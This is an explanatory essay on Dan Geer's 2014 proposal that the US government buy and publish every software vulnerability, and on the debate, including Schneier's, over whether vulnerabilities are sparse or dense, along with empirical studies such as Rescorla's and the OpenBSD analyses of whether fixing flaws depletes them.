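# Dan Geer's 2014 Black Hat keynote and the question of whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense

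## The keynote and the question Geer took from Schneier

Some software mistakes let attackers do things that a computer's owner never allowed. Finding and fixing these mistakes is expensive, and security specialists disagree about how much safer it makes software, because nobody knows how many mistakes remain. Dan Geer, an American security analyst, took up this disagreement in a much-quoted keynote at the Black Hat USA conference in Las Vegas on 6 August 2014. He proposed that the US government buy up the world's newly found flaws and publish them all, which he said made sense only if flaws are few enough to run out. He took the question of whether they are from an essay that the security writer Bruce Schneier had published in May.

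A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something the owner did not allow. An exploit is working code or a method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A patch is a change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the users who install it. A stockpile is a set of vulnerabilities that a government or other attacker keeps secret for later use. Vulnerabilities are sparse if there are few enough that finding and fixing them noticeably reduces what attackers can use, and dense if there are so many that fixing the ones found leaves attackers' options about the same.

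### The talk

Geer was then chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, which Black Hat (2014) described in its announcement of the talk as a not-for-profit investment firm supporting the missions of the CIA and the wider US intelligence community. He held a Harvard doctorate in biostatistics and had worked at MIT in the 1980s on the X Window System and the Kerberos authentication protocol. He was also the principal author of *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper that called Microsoft's dominance of desktop operating systems a threat to national security. Schneier was a co-author.

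In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, Geer (2014) told the audience that he held no security clearance, worked from open sources and spoke only for himself. Given his employer, listeners might otherwise have taken the talk as a hint of official thinking. He read his text for an hour to a crowd that Threatpost (2014) put in the thousands.

The text contained ten policy proposals. They covered mandatory reporting of serious security failures, net neutrality, liability for source code, striking back at attackers, the resilience of embedded devices, vulnerability finding, the right to be forgotten, internet voting, abandoned software, and the dependence of critical infrastructure on the internet. Geer put a short verdict in most of the headings, including "NO" for internet voting, "LIMITED YES" for striking back, and "HEGEMONY" for vulnerability finding, the sixth proposal.

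Geer framed the whole talk around realpolitik. He took its meaning from the historian E. H. Carr: whatever succeeds is right, whatever fails is wrong, and attempts to govern by principle cannot succeed. He added four premises of political realism. The international system is anarchic, states are its most important actors, each state acts as a single rational agent, and each cares first about survival. On those premises, it is sensible for a state to invest in cyberattack. Geer also thought attackers had the upper hand, and he repeated a remark by Chris Inglis, recently retired as deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), that if cyber conflict were scored like soccer, the score would be 462–456 after twenty minutes. Under realpolitik, defence would therefore be irrelevant, and the two sound choices would be to attack or to get out of the line of fire. Geer said he found this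 outlook distasteful and gave up advantage for principle every day in his own life.

Geer's plan to publish every flaw was defensive, but it fit such a talk because it did not depend on anyone's goodwill. Stockpiling flaws is rational for every state in the world he described, so he did not ask states to stop. He wanted the United States to pay to have the flaws published, which would make the stockpiles worthless.

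Geer put the two passages together himself that October, when Michal Zalewski wrote on the security mailing list Dailydave that a principled stand gains little in international affairs and that stockpiling zero-days ultimately harms the internet. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (the thread's subject line), agreed with both points, pasting in the realpolitik passage for the first and the entire sixth proposal for the second. The post is convenient for checking his wording because the American Rhetoric transcript of his spoken version breaks off during the third proposal.

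### From hobby to job

Geer began the sixth proposal with a short history of vulnerability finding. For a long time, people looked for vulnerabilities in their spare time and for bragging rights, so they announced a good find at once, before a rival could. Then software suppliers, including the makers of operating systems, improved their products so much that finding flaws took more than spare time. By about 2006, Geer reckoned, it had become a job. People who find flaws for profit do not share them. Better software had therefore led to less disclosure, and Geer concluded that the percentage of attacks using zero-days "must rise, and it has."

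Geer gave no figures for that last claim, and the security specialist Dan Guido challenged it on the same mailing list. Guido (2015), in *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, wrote that the industry catches about 30 zero-day exploits in use each year, excluding those in web applications. Even if that was twice the number for 2009, he wrote, it was a tiny fraction of all attacks, and defenders may simply have become better at noticing. Guido's figure is also an estimate from experience, but his argument is stronger because Geer's claim was about a percentage and Geer offered nothing on the total number of attacks.

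The history also bears on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, though Geer did not spell out how. If bug-finding turned from a pastime into full-time work because suppliers had cleaned up their code, then fixing flaws had made a difference, which is roughly what one would expect if vulnerabilities are sparse. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) makes the same argument using prices, noting that fifteen years earlier the NSA did not need to pay for Windows vulnerabilities because they "fell out of trees", whereas by 2016 an iPhone flaw could earn its finder $1 million. This evidence is only suggestive, because the price would also have risen if suppliers had removed the flaws near the surface and left a huge number deeper down.

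### Schneier's essay

Schneier's essay had appeared in *The Atlantic* by 20 May, when Goldsmith (2014) quoted from it in *Schneier on Hoarding v. Patching Vulnerabilities*. In it, Schneier discussed whether the NSA and US Cyber Command should stockpile vulnerabilities or disclose them so that they can be fixed. The agencies can't do both with the same vulnerability, because everyone uses the same software and a patch that protects American computers also protects foreign ones. A presidential review group, convened after Edward Snowden's leaks, had advised the government to hoard vulnerabilities only in rare cases and for short times. The American stockpile was secret, but Schneier guessed at its size from Stuxnet, the US-Israeli cyberweapon, which used four zero-days. He reasoned that a government that uses four in one operation probably holds a hundred or more.

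In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, Schneier says that resolving the dispute depends on whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix improves security because it removes a flaw that China may already know about and that criminals might have found next, and defenders can eventually remove most of the flaws. If they are plentiful, which Schneier said "seems to be true", American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different flaws. Patching the ones Americans find would then remove a small percentage of the total and make it hardly any harder for a criminal to find another.

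Schneier qualified this apparent argument for keeping a stockpile. He wrote that vulnerabilities vary in how hard they are to find, so tools and coding practices that remove whole classes of the easy ones greatly improve security. He also wrote that when one person finds a vulnerability, another person soon will, or recently has. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw that went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

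This can be reconciled with what he had said about the Americans and the Chinese finding different flaws, because some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 10,000 vulnerabilities and two teams each find 50. If every vulnerability is equally easy to find, the expected overlap is 50 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.25. If both teams draw their 50 from the same 200 easy ones, the expected overlap is 50 × 50 / 200, or 12.5, although the program still has 10,000 vulnerabilities. A high rate of rediscovery therefore does not prove that the total is small.

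Heartbleed is weak evidence for Schneier's claim about rediscovery. It is a single case, and the two years it went unreported count against the claim as much as the two discoveries within two days support it. Schneier also based his recommendation on other arguments. He argued that the United States depends more on computers than China, Russia or North Korea and so gains more from any fix, and that disclosure would win back some of the trust that American technology firms had lost through the NSA's surveillance. He concluded that the government should fix almost all the vulnerabilities it finds, "But not all, yet."

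### Six and six thousand

Geer credited Schneier by name in the keynote and cut the essay down to a few lines. Are vulnerabilities in software dense or sparse? If they are sparse, each one that somebody finds and fixes meaningfully lowers the number of ways in. If they are dense, fixing one more is a waste of the resources spent finding it. Then came the arithmetic: "Six-take-away-one is a 15% improvement", whereas six thousand take away one has no detectable value. (One sixth is in fact 16.7%. One six-thousandth is about 0.017%.)

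The numbers are easier to interpret as a defender's chance of disarming an enemy. If the enemy holds one vulnerability, equally likely to be any of those in the program, then fixing one at random has a one-in-six chance of disarming the enemy when the program has six flaws and a one-in-six-thousand chance when it has six thousand. The numbers are less convincing as a measure of safety, because an attacker needs only one flaw and the six-flaw program still has five. The advantage of the sparse case is that five more fixes would remove the rest.

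Geer's shorter version leaves out part of Schneier's argument. It treats all six flaws as alike, so it loses the distinction between easy and hard ones, which explained why two searchers might keep finding the same flaw. It also assumes that no new flaws appear, although programmers add them as they write new code. Guido raised this objection in his reply to Geer. He considered vulnerabilities sparse in programs such as the mail server qmail and the remote-login program OpenSSH, which change slowly and follow settled specifications. He considered them dense in JavaScript interpreters, the part of a web browser that runs programs embedded in pages. Companies compete on the speed of these interpreters and sometimes rewrite them several times a year, so new bugs probably arrive as fast as old ones are removed. Guido therefore saw density as a property that developers control in each program.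 Errata Security came to a related view, that vulnerabilities are sparse in well-studied programs such as Chrome, but that the world has so much code, changing so fast, that disclosure does not noticeably reduce the total.

### Whose question it was

Geer never claimed the question as his own, though many readers know it as his. The keynote's reference list cites Schneier's *Atlantic* essay as the source of the question. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) credited Schneier again and added that Eric Rescorla had asked something similar in 2004. In a column for USENIX, the computing association of which he is a past president, Geer (2019) still called it Schneier's "foundational question".

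The question is easy to misattribute because Schneier's essay contrasts "sparse" with "plentiful" and never uses the word "dense". The familiar pairing of "sparse" and "dense" is Geer's, as are the figures six and six thousand. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) says that "in Geer's terms" vulnerabilities are dense, which correctly credits Geer with the vocabulary but could easily be misread as crediting him with the question. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) added to the confusion by repeating the question and the arithmetic, including the 15 percent, without mentioning Schneier. The literature review in *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) goes back further and finds the question implicit in the 2003 Microsoft paper. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* (Aggarwal and Singh) makes the opposite mistake,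 crediting Schneier with the question but using Geer's numbers without crediting him.

Schneier was not the first to have the idea, even in 2014. A month before his essay, Bennett Haselton argued in Slashdot's *Bug Bounties Don't Help If Bugs Never Run Out* that, for any product, some amount of money will always be enough to find another vulnerability, however many the maker has already fixed. He called this amount the "infinite bug threshold" and compared it with the black-market price of a vulnerability. If the threshold is higher than that price, the maker can match the price and will have only a finite number of flaws to buy. If it is lower, criminals will always find it worthwhile to look for another flaw. In some ways Haselton's question is better than the famous one about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, because its answer depends on what attackers are willing to spend.

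The purchase plan was Geer's own and predated Schneier's essay, which mentions it in a list of positions people had taken on stockpiling. Geer took from Schneier the condition under which the plan would succeed, but they disagreed about whether that condition was met. Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, while Geer believed them "scarce enough for this to work". Geer's condition was also less strict than his six-flaw example suggests, since he thought the plan would eventually succeed if vulnerabilities were "even merely numerous". Spring quotes the two men side by side and judges that they reach similar conclusions in different words. That is right about policy, since both wanted the government to disclose far more than it did, but not about the number of vulnerabilities.

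Neither Schneier nor Geer had a count of vulnerabilities to support his view. Schneier favoured disclosure even if fixing one more flaw barely hinders an attacker, but Geer's plan depended on vulnerabilities being sparse. He told the audience that if they were dense, his plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and for the software suppliers who had to make the repairs.

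## The proposal to buy every vulnerability and publish it

Under Geer's plan, the US government would offer ten times any competing bid for a vulnerability, buy every one it could, and publish them all. Geer called this cornering the market and noted that "a couple of Texas brothers", the Hunts, had once cornered silver. He wanted the government to give away its supply rather than hold it back for profit as a speculator would, because a vulnerability that everyone knows about is worth much less to an attacker.

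The U.S. government was already a big buyer of exploits for its intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, according to Opinio Juris' *Should the U.S. Government Change Its Approach to Zero-Day Exploits?* (2014), a comment on the keynote. Geer proposed that it pay more and publish what it bought. Software companies could hardly have made the same offer. In 2012 the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian said that Google and Microsoft "will never win a bidding war with the army, navy or NSA", as quoted in Graham Cluley's *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt*.

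### The two intended effects

Geer expected that overpaying for vulnerabilities would draw more people into looking for them and so speed up discovery. He expected publication to "zero out whatever stockpile of cyber weapons our adversaries have". The United States would no longer need spies to learn which flaws its rivals held, because it would have a nearly complete inventory and would have shared it with the software suppliers.

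If publication made vulnerabilities a bad purchase for other buyers, their bids would fall, and so would the American price, which was set at ten times those bids. Taxpayers would save money, but some of the new searchers drawn by the high price would leave. A rival government could also make a sham bid, naming a high price for a flaw it did not want, at no cost to itself, and the United States would owe the seller ten times as much. Geer gave no rule for checking bids, though he had told the audience that none of his ten proposals was fully formed.

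"Zero out" is too strong in any case, because anyone can read about a published flaw and attack computers whose owners haven't installed a patch. Geer himself described the worst case in his fifth proposal. He said that cheap home routers run code that is four to five years old on average, and that their makers can no longer rebuild it from source. If one country had been keeping a flaw in such a router secret as a weapon, publishing it would let everyone use it. Geer's ninth proposal, to open the source code of abandoned products, might let somebody else write the missing patch, but owners would still have to install it.

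### Why holdouts would sell

Some sellers would refuse American money, like the one Geer imagined saying "I hate Americans; I sell only to Ukrainians". He answered that people increasingly use automated tools to find vulnerabilities, so somebody else will eventually find the same flaw and sell it to the Americans, who will publish it. Geer argued that the seller knows this and so feels an "irresistible" need to sell before his product goes out of date.

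This argument has a gap, because fear of rediscovery is a reason to sell quickly, and the holdout can sell quickly to the Ukrainians. The fear would affect the Ukrainians more, since they would offer less for a vulnerability that might soon be worthless. The size of the discount depends on the rate of rediscovery. If other people find 5% of secret vulnerabilities each year, a buyer has a 95% chance of still holding a secret one after a year and needs little discount. If they find 80%, the chance is 20%.

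Rediscovery matters even more for the flaws that governments find with their own staff. China's military researchers will not sell to the United States, so it can make their stockpile useless only by buying the same flaws from somebody else. Suppose there are 6,000 vulnerabilities, all equally easy to find, and a rival holds 100 of them. If the United States buys 600, the rival loses 10 on average. If there were only 1,000 in total, the same purchase would cause the rival to lose 60.

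The plan needs frequent rediscovery as well as a small total number of flaws. Rediscovery lets American purchases spoil the flaws that rivals hold now, and sparsity stops rivals from finding replacements. In his reply to Geer, Guido reckoned that finding a bug in sparse software probably takes years. A government that holds one of the six flaws in such a program can therefore expect to keep it for a long time, because few people are able to find it. If everybody keeps finding the same easy flaws but thousands of others remain, American purchases will spoil a stockpile quickly, but its owner can refill it. Geer said he believed that flaws are sparse, but his only support for frequent rediscovery was the remark about automation, and he gave no figure.

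### Earlier versions and the cost

Geer had made the recommendation before Black Hat. In May 2014 Schneier wrote in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, his blog's copy of the *Atlantic* essay, that Geer "recommends that the US government corner the vulnerabilities market and fix them all". Where Geer first said this is unclear. It may have been in one of the talks listed in *Three Speeches on Cybersecurity by Dan Geer* (Goldsmith, 2014), which he gave at the National Reconnaissance Office in November 2013, the RSA Conference in February 2014 and the NSA in March.

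In December 2013, Frei and Artes also argued in *International Vulnerability Purchase Program* that buying all vulnerabilities above black-market prices was "economically sound". They based their case on the worldwide financial losses that come with growing dependence on information systems, which criminals are quick to exploit. Their programme would be international and would only need to outbid the black market, whereas Geer wanted the US to pay ten times any competing offer. The Internet Governance Project also preferred to intervene on the buyers' side of the market, because rules for sellers could easily drive the trade underground. It suspected that much of the demand came from the US government itself.

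*The Washington Post* reported from documents leaked by Snowden that the NSA had set aside $25.1 million to buy vulnerabilities in fiscal 2013. Ten times that is $251 million, which is small for a national defence programme. But that figure covers only one buyer, and leaves out other American agencies, foreign governments and criminals, as well as the flaws people would find once the price went up. If six thousand vulnerabilities, Geer's figure for the dense case, each attracted a competing bid of $100,000, buying them all at ten times the bid would cost $6 billion.

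Geer said the purchases would cost less than the damage that exploits cause, according to CIO (2014). That comparison favors the plan too much, because the purchases have to cost less than the damage they *prevent*. If vulnerabilities are dense, attackers will switch to other flaws and still do most of the damage. The economic case for buying every vulnerability therefore depends, like the security case, on how dense vulnerabilities are, which is unknown.

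### Guido's reply

Guido, who attributed density to each program's architecture in his reply of 23 November 2014, suggested using bug bounties, which are software makers' payments for reported vulnerabilities, to tell dense programs from sparse ones. If a maker can buy flaws "off the street" for $500 and still patches more than ten in every monthly round, its program is probably dense. Buying more flaws is then mostly pointless, and the maker should spend the money on mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit, while it redesigns the program. If the redesign works, the lowest price for a given type of flaw should rise and fewer flaws should be on offer.

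Guido thought Microsoft already used bounties like this. Its bounty for Internet Explorer ran for just 30 days, which he took as an admission that nobody could find all the browser's bugs. A month was enough to learn which components were worst and how many people could attack them.

Guido opposed having the United States create a tenfold bounty, for both dense and sparse software. His answer for dense software was "clearly no", and he added that the bounty might even reward the developers of the worst-designed programs. Finding the last few bugs in sparse software could take years of work, and he thought the effort might be better spent on the program's architecture and on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that certain bugs are absent.

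On dense software, Guido and Geer disagree less than it seems, since Geer also said the plan would fail if vulnerabilities were dense. The main difficulty there is that attackers would still have plenty of flaws left, not the cost. If attackers' bids matched Guido's $500, buying ten flaws a month at ten times that price would cost $600,000 a year for one program. Guido's new point is that Geer's offer covers good and bad software alike, so the government would buy many flaws in programs where buying them achieves nothing. The offer would also make Guido's gauge unreliable for a while, because new searchers would push up the number of reports even in a program whose flaws were running out.

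The criticism that Geer would reward bad design is fair to his sixth proposal but less fair to the keynote as a whole. He expected suppliers to bear the cost of repairing every published flaw. His third proposal, written with Poul-Henning Kamp, would also make companies liable for the damage their software does in normal use, unless they supplied the source code and let users disable any part of it. A careless company would then face both repair bills and lawsuits, in which plaintiffs could use the government's publications as evidence. Guido is right that taxpayers would be paying for testing the company should have done if there were no liability rule.

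His objection about sparse software is harder to answer from Geer's text, because Geer never compares buying flaws with preventing them. But a better design doesn't protect people still running the old version, and the stockpiles Geer wanted to destroy consist of flaws in software already in use.

Guido did see a use for a smaller "national bug bounty", run by US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. It would cover software the country depends on, such as browsers, routers, phones and Windows. It would not have to pay ten times the going rate, because a researcher offered the same price by a foreign government and US-CERT might choose US-CERT for the public credit and the freedom to talk about the discovery. The government would pay only for results, however many years the search took. Guido also wanted makers of the most critical software either to prove their programs correct,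 with designs open to inspection, or to pay "a ton of money" into the bounty fund.

This is more practical than Geer's plan, but it fits poorly with Guido's own view that browsers' JavaScript interpreters are dense with vulnerabilities. A national bounty on browsers would keep particular flaws from foreign buyers, but they could easily get others. The bounty makes more sense for his other example, a lone researcher who stumbles on a flaw in the part of Windows that handles internet traffic.

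Guido also addressed Geer's closing caveat, which concerned machine-written code. Geer's colleagues in static analysis, the automated inspection of code, regularly saw web applications larger than two gigabytes with 20,000 variables. Geer said only a machine could have written those, so machines had written their vulnerabilities too, and this might change his analysis in a way he could not yet predict. Machines might add flaws faster than anyone could buy them. They might also repeat one mistake in thousands of places, in which case fixing the generator would keep that mistake out of all its future code. Guido replied that automated bug-hunting, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was promoting through its Cyber Grand Challenge, could in theory let the owners of dense software find nearly all of its bugs at once.

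### "Unilateral disarmament"

In the same May essay, Schneier reported that the FBI and the intelligence agencies regarded such proposals as "unilateral disarmament", because America would give up its secret vulnerabilities while its rivals kept theirs. Schneier replied that America gains more than its rivals from any fix, and that disclosure would restore its moral authority to negotiate limits on cyberweapons.

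Geer's text instead says that the plan is meant to disarm everybody else. The plan also commits the government to publish only the flaws it buys. The NSA could go on finding vulnerabilities and keeping them, although published purchases would expose some of those as well, so "disarmament" is an exaggeration. "Unilateral" is a more serious charge, because it depends on how often different researchers find the same flaws. The agencies would be largely right if American purchases rarely matched what China's own researchers had found, since the United States would then give up the vulnerabilities it bought while China kept most of those it had found itself.

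### What the government did instead

The government kept deciding case by case whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use against adversaries. Federal agencies make these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which was classified until the White House published a charter for it in November 2017. The National Security Council oversees the process, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The process deals with flaws the government already has, so it does not recruit more searchers.

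One test in these decisions is called NOBUS, for "nobody but us". It allows the NSA to keep a flaw if the agency believes nobody else will find it. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, called this judgement prone to "hubris and optimism". His evidence was a set of NSA vulnerabilities that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released that summer. Somebody had stolen them in 2013, and by the time of the release other people had independently discovered many of them. This supports Geer's guess about rediscovery better than Heartbleed does, but "many" is too vague to establish a rate of rediscovery.

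In 2026 the government added a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for the growing number of flaws that AI finds. President Trump ordered it on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed the Treasury to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteered to coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, find and validate them, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. In its July launch statement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking reports, using existing government authorities and resources.

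Neither document provides for buying vulnerabilities or requires the government to publish the ones it receives. The order has the Treasury consult the director of the NSA but sets no rule on whether the NSA may use a reported flaw before a patch exists.

Gold Eagle does disclose flaws, but in a more limited sense than Geer meant. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle uses VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon platform that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA uses for coordinated disclosure. Coordinated disclosure normally gives the supplier time to prepare a patch before the public learns of the flaw. CISA has since been replacing VINCE, and a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* requires all reports to the agency to go through a successor, VINCE-NT, after 17 November 2026.

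Gold Eagle thus depends on goodwill, whereas Geer wanted the government to pay for vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that researchers around the world would keep reporting directly to software maintainers whatever the clearinghouse did. She doubted that Carnegie Mellon's team could fund enough analysts, and warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for hackers. Geer's proposal would have left little to steal because the government would have published every flaw it bought, but hackers could have read what it published.

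## Measuring whether vulnerabilities run out

Ten years before Geer's keynote, researchers had begun to test whether fixing vulnerabilities uses up the supply. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so they counted discoveries. If a program contains a fixed number of flaws and people keep searching equally hard, discoveries should slow as flaws are fixed. If discoveries continue at the same pace for years, the supply may be very large. But programmers may also be adding flaws as fast as others remove them, or more people may be searching.

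### Rescorla's doubts

Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* uses data from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by the US standards agency NIST. ICAT did not record when programmers introduced each flaw, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest affected version. After cleaning the data, he had 1,391 vulnerabilities.

He borrowed his main model, Goel-Okumoto, from the study of software reliability. It assumes that people find flaws at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered, so the rate of discovery declines exponentially. If a program starts with N flaws, the rate at age t is N·k·e^(−kt), where the constant k determines how fast the supply shrinks.

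Rescorla looked for this decline in four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He found no significant downward trend in any of them, and the Windows data were so irregular that he couldn't fit the exponential curve. He then grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

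This is weaker than showing that the rate is constant. FreeBSD had 39 flaws over about three years, or roughly three per quarter, and a real decline could easily go undetected in numbers that small. The fitted lines sloped downwards for three of the four systems and for all four year groups, but most of the slopes were too uncertain to count as evidence of a decline.

When Rescorla pooled all the vulnerabilities, he did find a decline, with a half-life of about 2.5 years. (The paper gives 3.5 years elsewhere, and the fitted exponential implies 2.8.) He regarded this as the best case for depletion because pooling exaggerates the decline. A program released in 2000 could not have had a five-year-old flaw by 2003, so old flaws look rarer than they are.

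He drew a severe conclusion about policy. Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it, and many users are slow to install patches. If p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, publication reduces the expected damage only when

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage,

where private damage is what attackers do before anyone else knows about the flaw, and public damage is what they do after publication. If the supply of flaws is practically infinite, p is close to zero and publication does harm. Even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet delays the damage. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Rescorla calculated, the delay cuts its present cost to 89%, so an attacker's finding the flaw first would have to be at least 12% worse than a researcher's publishing it. He thought that unlikely.

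### Old code in OpenBSD

Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, thought ICAT's dates were too unreliable for this kind of modelling. He instead used OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system with a public record of every code change, which let him trace each flaw back to the day somebody wrote it. His first attempt, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), covered 39 flaws in version 2.2 found between December 1997 and May 2000. Two of the ten models he tried on the monthly counts fit acceptably. The estimate from one was about 4 remaining flaws, with an upper limit of 18, and the estimate from the other was about 11.

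Those estimates were far too low. A year later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tracked flaws in the code of version 2.3, released less than six months after 2.2, until November 2005. Their breakdown by release shows that 60 flaws in that code were found after about mid-2000, when Ozment's first data set ended. Ozment has since added a note telling readers to use the later analysis, in which depletion starts later and is slower. Both models had fit the past data well but missed most of the remaining flaws, which is a reason to distrust any estimate of how many remain.

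The larger study covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years and found 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of them in code that already existed when the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, but the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. The counts for the first six half-year releases were 5, 11, 6, 5, 12 and 12, so a study that ended in 2001 would have shown the rate of discovery rising. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42.

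The OpenBSD study is better evidence of depletion than Rescorla's is against it, because its dates are more accurate and it covers a longer period. But it examines only one unusually careful project. The two researchers chose OpenBSD partly because, if flaws were not running out there, they presumably weren't running out anywhere. A decline in OpenBSD, though, is only weak evidence of a decline in other software, such as Windows.

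They also had no measure of effort, so reports may have halved because fewer people were looking. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities and found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Additional people may have led to more fixes, or they may have joined because there were more flaws to fix.

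*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added Firefox data from 2011 to 2020. It found that both programs became less vulnerable over time, although today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. The longer series makes a passing loss of interest in finding vulnerabilities a less likely explanation for the decline.

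### Geer's frogs

In his April 2015 column, Geer proposed estimating the number of undiscovered flaws the way biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond. He described two methods.

Capture-recapture, which statisticians have also used to adjust the US census for people it missed, relies on the overlap between two catches. A biologist catches n1 frogs, marks them and lets them go, then later catches n2 frogs and finds that m2 of them have marks. The marked share of the second catch should be about the same as the marked share of the pond, so m2/n2 = n1/N, which gives

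N = n1 × n2 / m2.

If the biologist marks 41 frogs and later catches 62, of which 6 have marks, the estimate is 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424. Geer recommended a correction that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which lowers the estimate to 377. With so few marked frogs in the second catch, one more or less changes the estimate considerably. Catching 7 instead of 6 would have cut the uncorrected estimate to 363.

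Removal-capture uses the fall in the catch when the biologist keeps the frogs. Suppose two equally long hunts each catch the same fraction of the frogs then in the pond. The second catch is smaller only because the first n1 frogs have gone, so that fraction is (n1 − n2)/n1, and

N = n1² / (n1 − n2).

Catches of 78 and then 57 imply that each hunt takes about 27% of the frogs, and that the pond began with about 290.

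For software, a frog is a vulnerability and a pond is a program. Geer suggested hiring three or more independent teams to attack the same program, or three firms to inspect its code automatically, and comparing what they found. He knew of nobody who had used either method on zero-days specifically, but thought that the OpenBSD study amounted to removal-capture. Putting the study's two counts into the formula gives 58² / (58 − 28), or about 112 old flaws, which is 26 more than people had found. Ozment and Schechter's model implies from the same data that 42 were still to be found. If the second count had been 38, which is within their margin of error, the formula would have given a total of 168.

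Software also breaks the assumptions behind both methods. Capture-recapture assumes that every frog is equally easy to catch, but some vulnerabilities are obvious and others are nearly impossible to find. In the earlier example of a program with 10,000 flaws, where two teams each drew their 50 finds from the same 200 easy ones, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 12.5, or 200, which leaves out the other 9,800 flaws. Geer passed on a remedy from a 1993 study of design reviews at Bell Labs, sorting flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. This works only if different people find some of the same flaws in every group, and they may find none at all in the hardest group.

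The people searching differ too. A second team that is better at everything doesn't bias a capture-recapture estimate, since it finds more of the marked and unmarked flaws in the same proportion. Specialists are a bigger problem. If one team knows cryptography and the other knows memory errors, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then divides by zero even if the program has only a few dozen flaws. Geer added that the most skilled finders "are not talking", so the flaws they find are missing from the data.

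Changing code distorts removal-capture estimates most. If the first hunt removes 78 frogs from a pond of 290 and 78 new ones hatch before the second, the second catch will again be about 78, and the estimate of the pond's population will be infinite.

### A steady flow of patches

New flaws undermine the easiest test in the column. Geer suggested counting the patches issued over time for a large body of code. If patches kept up "a relatively constant hum", he wrote, flaws might be too dense for patching to reduce them. A reader calling himself Xiong Chiamiov objected in the comments on Schneier on Security's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015). In his experience, projects released security patches at a constant rate, but nearly all of them repaired newly released code. A constant rate therefore need not mean that the program as a whole was full of flaws.

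The objection is right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that each year programmers add b new flaws to a program, and people find and fix a share d of the flaws present. The number of flaws stops changing when fixes equal additions, so it settles at b/d. If b = 100, a program settles at 400 flaws when d = 0.25 and at 200 when d = 0.5. People then fix 100 flaws a year in both cases, so the patch count cannot distinguish the two programs, although one has twice as many flaws.

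The same example shows that the count of fixes can mislead when security improves. If the owners of the 400-flaw program raise d from 0.25 to 0.5, they will fix 200 flaws in the first year, 150 in the second and 125 in the third, and the number will then fall gradually towards 100. The extra work would eventually halve the stock of flaws, but somebody watching only the patches would see a temporary rise followed by a return to the old rate, and might conclude that the work had achieved nothing.

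If vulnerabilities kept being found at a steady rate in a program that nobody was changing, and people searched equally hard throughout, that would be good evidence that they are dense in that program. The result would not apply to other programs, since density varies between them, as Guido argued. For software still in development, researchers have to separate old flaws from new ones, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. Of the 140 vulnerabilities in their study, 53 were in code added during the study. Counting all patches together would have made the decline in old vulnerabilities harder to see.

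### How often two people find the same flaw

Even a perfect count of flaws would not show whether fixing one helps. Another commenter on the same post, "paul", pointed out that if attackers and defenders always found the same flaws, patching would be worthwhile even in dense software. Suppose defenders fix 100 flaws, 20 of which attackers would otherwise have found. The attackers lose those 20 whether the program has a thousand flaws or a million. They may find others, but that will take time.

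Rescorla had inferred the rate of rediscovery from the size of the supply, assuming that people find flaws in random order. Under that assumption, a huge supply makes rediscovery very rare. Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, objected on the Bugtraq mailing list that discoveries come in clusters. When researchers recognise a new type of flaw, many of them search older programs for it at the same time. Cramer's example was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in visitors' browsers. Rescorla did concede in the paper that some flaws might be obvious enough for people to rediscover, while a large supply of other flaws hardly shrank.

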